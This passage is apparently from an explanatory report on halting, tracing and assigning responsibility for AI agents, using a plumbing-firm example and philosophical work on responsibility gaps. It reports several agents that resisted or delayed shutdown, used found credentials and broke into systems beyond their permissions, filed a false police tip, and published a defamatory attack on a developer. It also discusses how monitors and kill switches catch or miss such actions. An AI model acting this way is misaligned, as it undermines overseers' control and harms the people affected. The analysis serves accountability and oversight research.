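The largest gap is between the robot in the game and the agents people use. The robot takes a press of the switch as evidence that its action was bad, whereas Kimi K3 treated a stop request as a deadline. Nobody has shown that training gives language models well-calibrated doubt about what people want, so the theorem describes a goal for developers but guarantees nothing about current products.

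Reaching that goal would have a downside. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more doubt than the evidence justifies is easier to correct but less useful. Thorstad raises a similar objection to a newer approach that trains agents not to care how long they run. In a simple game where an agent can collect more coins by extending play, such an agent chooses at random between a short game and a long one, so it gives up the extra coins about half the time, however many there are.

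### Kill switches and rollbacks

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that two standard safeguards will work well for agents. A kill switch shuts a system down when specified events occur, so someone has to foresee those events, which is hard when the agent meets new situations. A rollback returns a system to an earlier safe state, but after an irreversible action there may be no such state to return to.

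The first doubt seems too strong. OpenAI's monitoring tools raised alerts on 27 June and 19 July although its leaders had not foreseen a message board run by agents. The tools reacted to unusual network and credential activity, and such triggers can work even when nobody has predicted the agent's plan. The plumbing firm could likewise suspend its agent whenever the agent sends more than ten texts in an hour, whatever the reason. However, broad triggers cause more false alarms and miss harm that looks like ordinary work, such as a single text that reschedules an urgent visit.

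The doubt about rollbacks is better founded. The firm can restore Wednesday's calendar, but it would lose every booking staff have taken since. It can correct a text only by sending another, and by then the customer may already have taken the morning off work.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to bring high-risk systems to a halt in a safe state, using a "stop" button or something similar. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the Act requires the supplier to design for this kind of oversight, but does not clearly require the deployer to implement the more complex measures. The deployer must, however, assign competent people, monitor the system and suspend it if serious risks appear. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models doesn't discuss emergency stops for the models themselves.

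### Stopping halfway through a job

Halting an agent partway through a job can do more or less harm depending on the order of its steps. Suppose the plumbing firm's agent moves a visit by cancelling the old slot, booking a new one and then texting the customer. If someone halts it after the first step, the customer has no visit and doesn't know it. If the agent instead books the new slot first, texts the customer and cancels the old slot last, a halt at any point leaves at least one booking in place, and the worst result is that a plumber turns up when nobody is home.

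Long jobs benefit from the same kind of planning. If an agent saves its progress only at the end, stopping it after six hours loses all six hours of work, so the person deciding whether to stop it will hesitate. Saving after each stage reduces the loss to a few minutes of work. It also speeds up the decision to stop, which was the weakest step at OpenAI.

One option is to let the agent reach the next safe point before it halts. Moving one visit takes seconds, so the delay is usually harmless. But models in the *ShutdownMod* tests also gave being "nearly finished" as a reason to carry on. Ordinary software should therefore define the safe points and enforce a time limit, perhaps 30 seconds, after which it cuts off the agent's access whether or not the visit has a new slot. The office manager then needs a list of what the agent had finished, so she can phone any customer it left without a plumber.

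## Tracing an agent's action back to a person

After phoning the customers, the plumbing firm still has to find out why its agent texted them the wrong times. The agent may have misread a date, or an employee may have typed the wrong one into its instructions. Until the firm knows which, it can't say who should explain the mistake or pay for it. An investigator would need to answer five questions.

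| Question | What would answer it | How the answer gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent acted? | An account that only the booking agent uses | The agent shares a login with three staff |
| Which model and instructions did it run on? | A dated copy of both for each job | The product builder switches models overnight and keeps no record |
| Whose permissions did it use? | The access token behind each text | The agent used a password it found in an old email |
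| Who set its scope? | A list of its limits, with a name beside every change | Somebody raised a limit last year and has since left |
| Who knew about the problem, and when? | A log of alerts and complaints | A customer rang to complain and nobody wrote it down |

Shared and borrowed logins seriously hinder tracing because they point to the wrong person. If the agent uses the owner's login, the calendar will show that the owner moved the visit. Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, reports that an OpenAI agent used credentials it had found online to reach US Census Bureau data. To the bureau, this probably looked like access by the credentials' owner.

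A coordinating agent might start another agent for a ten-minute job, and that helper's records may disappear when it shuts down. If each handover has a 95% chance of leaving a record of who asked for the work, a chain of ten handovers has about a 60% chance of being fully recorded. One missing record is enough to stop an investigator working backwards from a mistaken refund. Running the agents again may not help, because they behave inconsistently.

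### A false tip to the police

On the night of 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a made-up tip about unsolved murders through a Philadelphia police website. It claimed to recall "seeing someone matching the description in the area" and asked the police to get in touch, but left the name and contact fields empty.

*Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (Hutchinson, 2026) explains that Anthropic had told the model to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms.

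The website marked the tip as spam, and homicide investigators never received it. The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found it in the website's records, and called the delay "unacceptable".

Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and took another nine days to tell the police. A rule requiring notice within three days of discovery would have cut the total delay only from 81 days to 75, because most of it passed before anyone at the company knew there was something to report. Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026) reports Anthropic's explanation that its reviews had previously focused on cybersecurity tests.

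Once Anthropic looked, it could identify the model, the task and the instructions. The police could hardly have done so from a form with no name on it, so the investigation depended on Anthropic's decision to look for and report a problem it had caused. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. That seems fair, although luck may have limited the impact here, since officials haven't explained why the tip went to spam.

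### An agent with an anonymous operator

In February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offered a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a popular programming library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the library, turned it down. Willison (2026) recounts that the agent behind the account replied with a link to a blog post it had written about his "prejudice". The agent had gone through Shambaugh's past contributions and built a story about hypocrisy, according to The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*. At that point the agent was still active, and nobody had claimed responsibility.

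The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source software. The operator apologised and claimed not to have commissioned the post or read it before it appeared.

The agent ran in OpenClaw on an isolated virtual machine, with its own accounts. The operator switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent did. In an account copied on Longterm Wiki, Shambaugh notes that the operator did not explain why the agent kept running for six days after the attack.

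Isolation and separate accounts are good security practice and protected the operator's personal data from the agent, but they also removed most of what could have connected the agent to its operator. A separate account helps an investigator only if someone has recorded who owns it. GitHub and the model companies may have held sign-up or payment details, but Shambaugh would have needed to know which companies to ask and probably to get a court order.

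| | Philadelphia tip | Attack on Shambaugh |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent** | Unknown to the police until Anthropic told them | A GitHub account, visible from the start |
| **Model and instructions** | Claude Haiku 4.5, with instructions that Anthropic has described | Several models, with instructions known only from the operator |
| **Permissions** | None needed, since the form was public | Accounts set aside for the agent |
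| **Who set the scope** | Anthropic | An anonymous person |
| **When the affected party knew** | After 81 days | When the agent posted the link |

An anonymous confession is hard to check. The operator may have told the truth about not commissioning the post, or may have given the agent instructions that made an attack likely. Either way, Shambaugh got only part of an explanation and had nobody he could question or sue.

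### Identifiers and delegated authority

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) assesses identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs as ways to make agents easier to trace. An identifier shows whether an agent is involved in an interaction, and which one. Watermarks can show that text or an image came from an AI, but an identifier would also cover actions that can't be watermarked, such as a payment or a changed booking.

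It could work like a car's number plate. Shambaugh would have seen a number, and a registry would have held the owner's name and released it only under agreed conditions. *Using the NANDA Index Architecture in Practice* (2025) proposes something similar for businesses, with records of each agent's identifier, owner, permissions and past tasks. Administrators could also pause or shut down an agent. Part of the motive is commercial, because a company that rents out its agents needs to know how much time to bill for.

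Current products are far from this. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 prominent agents, found that most did not tell users or third parties by default that they were AI. An operator who wants to stay hidden can also leave out the identifier, since anyone can modify open-source software like OpenClaw. Websites could refuse agents that have no identifier, but they would first have to recognise them as agents. In the Shambaugh case, part of Willison's evidence was a row of crab, shrimp and lobster emoji on the account's profile, which resembled OpenClaw's branding.

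Inside a company, credentials that record delegated authority are more promising. When the booking agent asks the texting service to send a message, its token could show that the office manager authorised the job, that the booking agent is doing it, and that the permission covers four phone numbers until six o'clock. If the booking agent passed work to the invoice agent, the new token would add the invoice agent to the chain and keep the office manager's name at the top. The texting service could reject any request with an incomplete chain.

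The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun work on this. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, propose a project that would link agents to particular users and log each action under the agent's own identity. Some of the parts already exist, including OAuth, a standard that lets an app use someone's account without knowing their password. OAuth is the main way to authorise agents that reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common method of connecting agents to tools.

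Booth and colleagues leave the hardest questions open for comment. One is whether an agent's identity should last for one task or stay fixed. A temporary identity limits the damage if somebody steals it, but the firm then has to keep a record of thousands of expired identities. Another is how to tie an action to a person's authorisation so that the person can't later deny giving it. Even a perfect solution would prove only that the office manager authorised texts to those customers, not that she wanted them to contain the wrong time.

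The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the outline of a November conference talk on NIST's next steps. The goal is a practical guide for organisations, so many firms may not use the results for some time. The initial project leaves out external agents from untrusted sources. That is a sensible place to start, because a company can control its own agents, but it means the work would help the plumbing firm much more than it would have helped Shambaugh.

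### Audit trails and who holds them

An audit trail records what an agent did, on whose authority and with which permissions. Agents have an advantage over people here because designers can make them produce detailed records automatically, as *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out. The same work warns that agents operate too fast and on too large a scale for ordinary monitoring. A log is also better evidence of what an agent did than of why it did it.

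A firm may be tempted to edit its own log. A standard protection is to give each entry a fingerprint, a short code that software calculates from the entry and the previous fingerprint. Changing an entry then changes its fingerprint and every later one. The firm could still recalculate the whole series, so it would need to deposit the latest fingerprint with an outsider every day. This would expose later edits but would not reveal an action that the software never logged.

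Selective searching is harder to prevent than editing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company looked for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during tests:

1. It first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, and found three incidents.
2. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, staff came across a set that the scan had missed. They contained a fourth incident, from January.
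3. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that this search flagged, and found nothing else as severe.

Anthropic deserves some credit for reporting its own oversight, but the fourth incident was discovered only because the company was preparing to show its records to somebody else, which is a good argument for outside access. Access alone isn't enough, though. Reading 9.2 million transcripts at a minute each would take one person about 77 working years, so an outside investigator would also need software, preferably software that doesn't rely solely on the model under investigation.

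A search can also miss actions it wasn't designed to find. Anthropic published these results on 9 September and discovered the false police tip only 19 days later. The tip may have been outside the material Anthropic searched, or the search may have missed it because filling in a public form is much less serious than a break-in.

### What developers disclose

An investigator will often want to know whether the developer had already tested for the fault, but public information seldom shows this. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that the Index's researchers found no public information for 198 of 1,350 items (15%) and for 135 of 240 safety items (56%). According to Free Malaysia Today's *Crucial safety info missing on AI agents* (2026), 25 of the 30 agents had no published internal safety results and 23 had no information on third-party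 testing.

Safety disclosure was only a little better for the most autonomous agents. Of the 13 that the researchers judged to be at the frontier of autonomy, the AI Agent Index's *Further Details* lists four with published safety evaluations of the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Evaluations of the underlying model are a poor substitute, since they may leave out the agent's tools and permissions. However, developers may have run tests they didn't publish, and the Index's data end in December 2025.

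### Telling the people affected

Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed unintended actions by their agents in the autumn of 2026. In October, the leaders of a White House AI task force called on companies to disclose such behaviour immediately, provide a remedy to those affected and cooperate with the police. They told Axios that notification and remediation were "not optional". These demands are separate from any legal duty to keep records and report incidents.

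A public report and a notice to the affected party serve different purposes. Anthropic says it notified every government agency involved in its October cases, but it left their names out of its report, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons, but people who rely on those websites can't tell from the report whether an agent interfered with a service they use. The Philadelphia police have not said publicly which murder the false tip concerned, so the victim's family may not know about the tip.

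The plumbing firm's task is easier because it has a list of its customers. It should tell each one that an AI agent sent the wrong time, what the right time is and whom to ring. Customers who know that an agent was involved can ask for the record behind the text. If they think a receptionist made the mistake, they probably won't ask, and the firm may never learn that the agent makes it every week.

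### The costs of keeping track

Logs detailed enough to reconstruct the agent's mistake would include the note about the baby, the address and perhaps the times when nobody is home, so they would be more useful to a thief than the calendar. Chan and colleagues describe versions of each measure that collect more or less data, and they discuss the risks to privacy and the concentration of power. Concentration of power has become a more concrete worry since 2024, because nearly all the agents in the Index rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini. If model developers kept full logs, three companies could see a large share of the work people delegate to agents worldwide.

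Mandatory identifiers would also have drawbacks, because some people have good reasons to run an agent anonymously, such as an employee who uses one to gather evidence against an employer. A registry that releases names only to a court would protect them better than a public one, but it would be an attractive target for hackers and for governments that want to identify their critics.

Audit trails, like planted errors, can also become a way to monitor staff. A log might show that the office manager approved a harmful change after spending four seconds on it, and that she had already handled 60 other requests that morning. She would be easy to blame, because her name is on the approval and the log may not record who decided that one person should handle so many requests. An audit trail should therefore include decisions about staffing and settings, with the names of the managers who made them.

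The firm can reduce some of these drawbacks by keeping different records for different lengths of time. It might delete customers' notes and the text of messages after 90 days, but keep the times, permissions and approvals for several years. An investigator could still find out who had authorised an old message, but not what it said. Ninety days would have been just long enough for the Philadelphia tip, which took 81 days to reach the police, but too short for the break-in that Anthropic found in August, seven months after it happened.

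## Who is to blame when no person chose the action

Suppose the plumbing firm's records are complete and show that nobody typed a wrong date. The office manager gave clear instructions and the agent had only the permissions it needed, but it confused the day with the month. The firm can name everyone involved and still not know whether any of them did something wrong. Some philosophers think nobody deserves blame in a case like this. Others think somebody nearly always does, although it may not be the person who gets blamed.

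### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a harm for which nobody seems to deserve blame. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) introduced the idea by looking at how people ordinarily assign blame for harm caused by machines. Someone who uses a candle in the normal way and burns the house down is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles are not supposed to explode. People blame whoever had control, and the user controls a product only as long as it behaves as the manufacturer specified.

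A machine that keeps learning after its sale upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines a Mars vehicle that stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, notes how difficult each stretch was, and uses these records to choose its route. If it drives into a hole, its operator on Earth gave no such command. The programmer can say that the learning method was sound and that the vehicle relied on experience it gained on Mars. Similarly, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower might leave an executive stuck on the 34th floor for half an hour, although its maker could not have predicted this. The argument runs as follows:

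1. People deserve blame for an outcome only if they had control over it and knew the relevant facts.
2. A machine that learns can act in ways that its makers and users could neither predict nor control.
3. So nobody deserves blame for what it does in those cases.
4. Society will not give up such machines, so it has to find another way to deal with the harm.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies similar reasoning to an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers may have warned the military that it could attack the wrong targets, and once it learns from experience, blaming them is like blaming parents for what their adult children do. It makes more sense to blame the commander, since people already blame officers for artillery shells that land off target. But a commander doesn't control a weapon that really chooses its own targets the way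 an officer controls artillery. Blaming the machine makes no sense either, because punishment requires something that can suffer.

Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who can act on their own but are too young to bear the blame. He believes a just war requires somebody to be responsible for each death, so he concludes that armies should not use these weapons. Matthias thinks doing without learning machines is unrealistic.

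Today's agents fit neither example well. A language model usually stops learning before customers use it, so the product builder can test the same model the plumbing firm will run. Testing has limits, and Matthias is right that nobody can simply read what a neural network has learned. But the agent's mistake with the date is much more like a stray shell than a decision to kill prisoners, and Sparrow accepts that whoever fires a shell is responsible for where it lands.

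### Control over a risk

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, disputes the premise that the commander lacks control. He says that a person controls an outcome if they could give an order that settles whether it happens. This means that in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome must occur if they give the order and not occur if they don't.

By this definition, a commander who sends an armed drone on patrol does not control whether it bombs a particular group of soldiers, because in a similar situation it might have picked another target. But the commander does control whether the drone might bomb anyone. Himmelreich compares this with a killer who has two captives and a machine that kills one of them at random. Nobody would accept the killer's lack of control over which captive dies as an excuse.

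The killer's bad intentions may be affecting our judgement, so Himmelreich adds a case without them. The head of a mountain rescue team orders a risky attempt to save an injured climber, and both the climber and a ranger die. The order may have been reasonable, in which case the leader doesn't deserve blame. The leader still has to explain why the risk was worth taking, and perhaps apologise.

This reply is good but limited. Himmelreich agrees that the commander is not responsible for the particular bombing, only for running the risk of it. He also sets aside the half of the premise about blame that concerns what people knew.

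The plumbing firm's owner often knows enough about the risk to be open to blame. If the agent gets 1% of reschedulings wrong and handles 300 a year, there is a 95% chance that it will make at least one mistake that year. The owner can't predict which customer will get the wrong time but can be nearly sure that one will. Matthias dismisses such statistics because they can't rule out an error in any given case. But people often blame each other for taking risks, and a driver who speeds through a village can be blamed without knowing whom the car might hit. Whether the owner deserves blame depends on whether the firm took reasonable precautions, such as having someone check the urgent visits.

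The gap argument is more persuasive when the agent makes a kind of mistake nobody had reason to expect. Few people would have predicted that a coding agent would publish an attack on Scott Shambaugh for turning down its contribution. Now that this has happened, the next operator whose agent does it will find it harder to claim that it was unexpected.

### Whether anything is missing

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard accepts that sometimes nobody deserves blame, but denies that this leaves a responsibility gap. Danaher (2022) summarises Tigard's argument in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*. If we can trace the harm to a responsible person, there is no gap. If we can't, and the machine is not a suitable target for blame, then it is a mistake to demand that someone take the blame, and there is still no gap.

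People do react this way to floods, but the customers could have blamed a receptionist who carelessly sent the wrong times. Himmelreich defines a gap as existing only if a person who did the same thing would have been responsible. Even if the wish for a culprit is misguided, the firm that replaces the receptionist with an agent takes away someone who could have explained the mistake, apologised for it and been more careful next time.

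Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, discuss a related view held by the philosophers Simpson and Müller. When a bridge collapses even though everyone took reasonable precautions, society accepts that nobody is to blame. Simpson and Müller would accept the same for AI, provided that its makers reduce failures as far as technology allows and minimise the risk to each person. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that nobody has settled what reasonable care means for AI. If engineers set the standard, they may sincerely conclude that they did all anyone could expect. For much the same reason, courts judging medical negligence have moved away from relying only on doctors' opinions.

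A person could also agree in advance to answer for whatever a machine does. Champagne and Tonkens call this "blank check" responsibility in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* and suggest that someone of sufficiently high standing could accept it for military robots. Baum and colleagues require no such promise for AI agents. They argue that whoever sets an agent's rules must answer for what it does, regardless of fault, because that person had the chance to take precautions. Having to answer for the agent does not make that person blameworthy. The plumbing firm's owner could owe customers an explanation and an apology for a mistake that no reasonable owner would have prevented.

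### Meaningful human control

Many governments have said that people must keep "meaningful human control" over weapons, without agreeing on what the phrase means. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, offer a definition that applies to other systems too. They agree with Matthias that blame requires control, but reject the premise that an autonomous system has to be outside it. Putting a person in the loop is not enough, because someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on controls very little. They set two conditions:

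- **Tracking.** The system must respond to the relevant human reasons and to the relevant facts. The test with two copies of Thursday's schedule checks for this.
- **Tracing.** It must be possible to trace what the system does to at least one person, among those who design or use it, who has a proper moral understanding of it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci explain that this person must know what the system can and cannot do, and must recognise that others may rightly hold them responsible for it.

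An audit trail can be complete without meeting the tracing condition. The firm's log may lead to the office manager, who authorised the texts but did not know that the agent sometimes confuses days and months. The product builder's engineers may have seen this in testing but consider wrong appointments the plumber's problem. The firm and the product builder would then have a full record of the mistake, but nobody at either would have both understood the agent's limits and accepted responsibility for them. The product builder could help a good deal by telling customers about the errors it finds.

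These conditions do not require a person to approve every action. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that a self-driving car could meet them without supervision on a dedicated lane, with readable signs and fairly predictable traffic. They doubt that a system could meet them on a battlefield, or if it reprogrammed itself in ways that no longer reflected its designers' reasons. This somewhat supports narrow deployment, because rescheduling visits is more like driving on a dedicated lane than running a whole business is.

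The main difficulty is deciding whose reasons count. The owner wants short drives, the office manager wants fewer angry phone calls, and the customer wants heating. Baum and colleagues point out that the original framework leaves this question open. An agent could track the owner's reasons perfectly and still treat the customer badly.

### Four gaps with different remedies

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think much of the debate has mixed up several problems. They separate four gaps, shown here with examples from the plumbing firm and an imaginary council.

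| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | Everyone took reasonable care, and the agent still misread the date |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain the action to the people it affects | The office manager can't tell a customer why the agent chose that time |
| Public accountability | A public body that can explain its decisions to citizens | A council schedules repairs with a contractor's agent, and neither can say why one tenant waited a month |
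| Active responsibility | People who see preventing harm as their job, and who are able to do it | The product builder's engineers ignore wrong appointments |

Closing one of these gaps may leave the others open. If the agent gave clear reasons for its choices, the office manager could answer customers' questions, but those reasons would not prove anyone could have predicted the mistake. A compensation scheme would pay the customers, but a company that can easily afford the payments may see no reason to change its product.

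Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also deny that learning machines created the culpability gap. In any large organisation, many people may each contribute a little to a harm, and each may have a fair excuse. AI makes this worse by adding more parties and making the system harder to understand. But they argue that a manager can be culpable for allowing a car on the road while knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour. This seems right, and it weakens Matthias's argument considerably. A company that knows its product is unpredictable has a reason to test it more, limit what it can do, or keep it off the market.

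### When a gap might be welcome

Danaher accepts that machines can create responsibility gaps but questions the assumption that they are always bad. He focuses on tragic choices, where two obligations conflict and any decision leaves one unmet. For example, a doctor may have time to save only one of two patients. People cope with such choices by persuading themselves there was no real conflict, by passing the decision to someone else, or by making it and living with the consequences.

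Passing the decision to another person only moves the burden, but Danaher argues that passing it to a machine can reduce that burden, since nobody has to feel that they personally abandoned the other patient. The benefit disappears if people insist on blaming a person anyway, so it depends on accepting the gap in responsibility. He claims only that this is sometimes worthwhile, and adds that some systems make tragic choices harder.

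Suppose two houses have no heating, one with a baby and one with a frail 85-year-old, and only one plumber is free. The office manager might be glad to let the agent choose. But somebody must either decide whether the agent should put babies ahead of old people or choose to leave that to the model. The owner can think about this calmly beforehand, which is probably better than making the office manager choose at six in the morning. This moves the responsibility to the owner but does not remove it. Danaher's argument also doesn't excuse the texts with the wrong times, because reading a date involves no conflict of duties.

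### Blaming the nearest person

Employees may have more reason to fear being blamed for what a machine does than philosophers have to fear that nobody will be. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines several well-known accidents involving automated systems and the press coverage of them. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when a system fails, despite having had little control over it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. According to the ethnography organisation EPIC, this protects the technology by putting the blame on the nearest human operator, either by accident or on purpose.

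Memex's *Moral crumple zones*, a column for the *Observer*, lists as examples the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of a crashed Air France plane, and the safety driver in Uber's fatal crash. Approval prompts could put office workers in the same position. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, so the office manager's name on an approval is weak evidence that she could realistically have prevented the harm.

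There is some recent evidence of how this feels at work. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) describes a study by Christine Lee, Min Kyung Lee and Bilge Mutlu, who interviewed 16 US workers in healthcare, finance and management. All of them regularly used AI systems that support decisions. The researchers found three arrangements:

- **Assistant.** The AI advises a professional, who makes the decision and answers for it.
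- **Arbiter.** The AI makes the decision, such as whether to approve a loan, and the worker explains it to the customer.
- **Manager.** The AI sets a schedule or allocates work, and anyone who departs from its choice has to justify doing so.

Workers under an arbiter had the largest gap between what they were held responsible for and what they could decide. One finance worker said, "I'm the person sitting in front of the customer." These workers wanted explanations they could pass on, and a way to report circumstances the system had missed, such as a bankruptcy caused by a medical emergency.

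The researchers chose the 16 workers as contrasting cases, so the study shows that the arrangement exists but not how common it is. They also did not interview the managers who had bought the systems. The workers mostly described the strain of defending a decision they had not made, which is different from taking the blame for an accident. A field study in banking, recruitment and biotechnology, also described by SmarterArticles, similarly found that workers were expected to justify decisions that an AI had made.

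In September 2026, *MIT Sloan Management Review* and Boston Consulting Group asked a panel of experts whether they agreed that "Responsible governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail." Of the 29 who replied, 72% agreed. One of them, the chief executive Amit Shah, called the autonomous decision maker a fiction that allows "blame laundering with better vocabulary". The result shows that many informed people share this worry, but it does not show what happens to companies that govern agents in this way, and the panellists may have understood "autonomous" differently.

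The article about the panel recommends naming a human accountable for every decision and spreading responsibility among the developers, the company that deploys the agent and the people who set its scope. As SmarterArticles points out, naming someone is far easier, and a company might do nothing else. If the plumbing firm names the office manager, it should also give her the power to suspend the agent and refuse it new permissions, and enough time to read its records. If the owner wants to keep those powers, the firm should name the owner instead.

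### "Rogue" agents and management decisions

People can also shift blame from themselves by talking about the software. Nguyen and colleagues think AI companies do this when they describe the agents that broke into Hugging Face as "rogue", "autonomous" or "misaligned". Their Princeton report examines the incident in terms of "AI model hazards", meaning conventional failures of operational and technical safeguards. They argue that people at OpenAI set the agents' goals and limits, that the company deliberately loosened its rules for some of the work, and that nothing suggests the agents could not be controlled. They think investigators who begin with the model's behaviour may end up arguing the company's case.

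*The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) makes a similar complaint about the word "autonomous". Engineers use it for a system that can carry out operations without a prompt at each step, while philosophers in the tradition of Kant use it for someone who can choose moral principles and live by them. An agent could be a candidate for blame only if it had the second kind of autonomy, and no current system does. When a company explains a deleted database by saying that its agent acted autonomously, it leaves out the people who set the permissions, trained the model and deployed it.

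In its own account, OpenAI admits many of the management failures and also stresses that the agents' behaviour was misaligned. Both explanations can be true. If a dog known to bite gets out through an open gate and injures someone, its temperament and the gate both help to explain the injury, and the owner deserves the blame. The agents' behaviour explains how the break-in happened, while management's decisions explain why the agents had the opportunity and why nobody stopped them sooner.

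Misalignment is also a poor excuse once a company knows about it. Before May, OpenAI could perhaps have said that it did not expect agents in a test to set up their own message board. That defence was much weaker by July, when the company resumed the tests after its staff had seen several warnings. Himmelreich's reply to the gap argument applies here, because people at OpenAI could have controlled the risk by leaving the tests switched off, even if they could not predict the attack on Hugging Face.

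Nguyen and colleagues are less convincing if they mean that the model's behaviour hardly matters. In early July, OpenAI's responders did treat the problem as a conventional security failure, and the tests soon resumed. Anyone who had asked what the model might have learned would have had a better reason not to resume them. Investigators therefore need to understand the behaviour, partly to judge how reckless it was to continue testing.

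Blame is harder to assign to individuals than to the company. Warnings did not reach everyone who needed them, so each person may have a partial excuse that the company as a whole does not have. Whoever was responsible for getting such warnings to the people in charge may deserve the strongest criticism, but the public record does not identify that person.

### The school in Minab

The problem may remain even when a person makes the final decision, as a strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab shows. *Newsweek*'s *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that the strike killed about 120 children during the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Maven, an AI-enabled system from the software company Palantir, helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

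The role of AI in the strike is disputed. Press reports that cite US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. In June, The Next Web reported Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. If he is right about the final decision, the weapon did not choose its own target. But Sparrow saw that a version of his problem would remain. He gives the example of a fighter pilot whose display uses AI to mark other aircraft as friends or enemies. A pilot who fires because of a wrong label has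 made a decision, but based it on information there was no time to check.

A thousand targets in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds. Many people would have shared the work, and they may have checked some targets days earlier, so the average doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school. It does mean investigators should find out. The table lists some possible findings, and more than one could be true.

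| Possible finding | Who would be the likeliest to deserve blame |
|---|---|
| Nobody had updated the record of what the building was | The people in charge of the target data, whether or not AI used it |
| The software presented old intelligence as if it were current | Its designers, and the officials who accepted it without adequate testing |
| An officer received a warning and went ahead | That officer, and anyone who gave an order to ignore it |
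| Officers had too little time to check | The commanders who set the pace |

Only the third finding would put most of the blame on the person who made the final decision. In the other cases, that person might be another moral crumple zone. Even a finding that the software worked as designed would not settle who is to blame, because people also chose the design and decided how much to rely on it.

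In *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, Filler (2026) argues that the moral burden must stay with the humans who decide when and how to use force. He adds that refusing to use AI could also be wrong if using it might reasonably have reduced harm to civilians. A commander therefore can't avoid responsibility just by choosing a slower, all-human process. With either method, the officer who approves a strike needs to know how old the intelligence is and must be free to refuse.

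## How the law assigns liability for what agents do

A court can order a company to pay for an agent's mistake even if nobody deserves blame. But a customer who wants compensation has to decide whom to sue, and what she must prove depends on the kind of claim.

Suppose the plumbing firm gives its agent access to the whole office mailbox. A customer asks for her boiler records, and the agent emails her full file to a stranger with a similar name. The file contains her address, alarm code and the hours when the house is empty. A week later, somebody uses the code to get in and steals £6,000 of jewellery.

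She can't sue the agent. Software has no legal personality, as TechRadar's *When AI agents go rogue, the law doesn’t disappear* explains, so it cannot appear in court, hold a legal duty or pay damages. The possible defendants are the plumbing firm, the company that built the scheduling product, and the developer of the model inside it.

### What the customer has to prove

The details vary between countries, but in Britain, the United States and Canada she would have roughly four kinds of claim.

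| Claim | Against the plumbing firm | Against the product builder | Against the model developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | It carelessly gave the agent too much access or too little checking | It was careless in design, testing or warnings | It was careless in training or testing the model |
| Product liability | Usually no claim, since the firm sells a service | The software was defective | The model was a defective component |
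| Agency law | The agent's act counts as the firm's own | Usually no claim | Usually no claim |
| Contract | The firm broke a promise to handle her data with care | No contract with her | No contract with her |

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. A person suing for negligence must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, that the defendant was careless, that the carelessness caused her loss, and that the law compensates for losses of that kind.

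The mailbox is her best evidence of carelessness. An agent that sends out boiler records needs one customer's records at a time, and according to TechRadar, investigators are likely to ask why an agent had access it did not need. US judges sometimes use a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in a 1947 case about a drifting barge. A defendant is careless if it skips a precaution for which:

B < P × L

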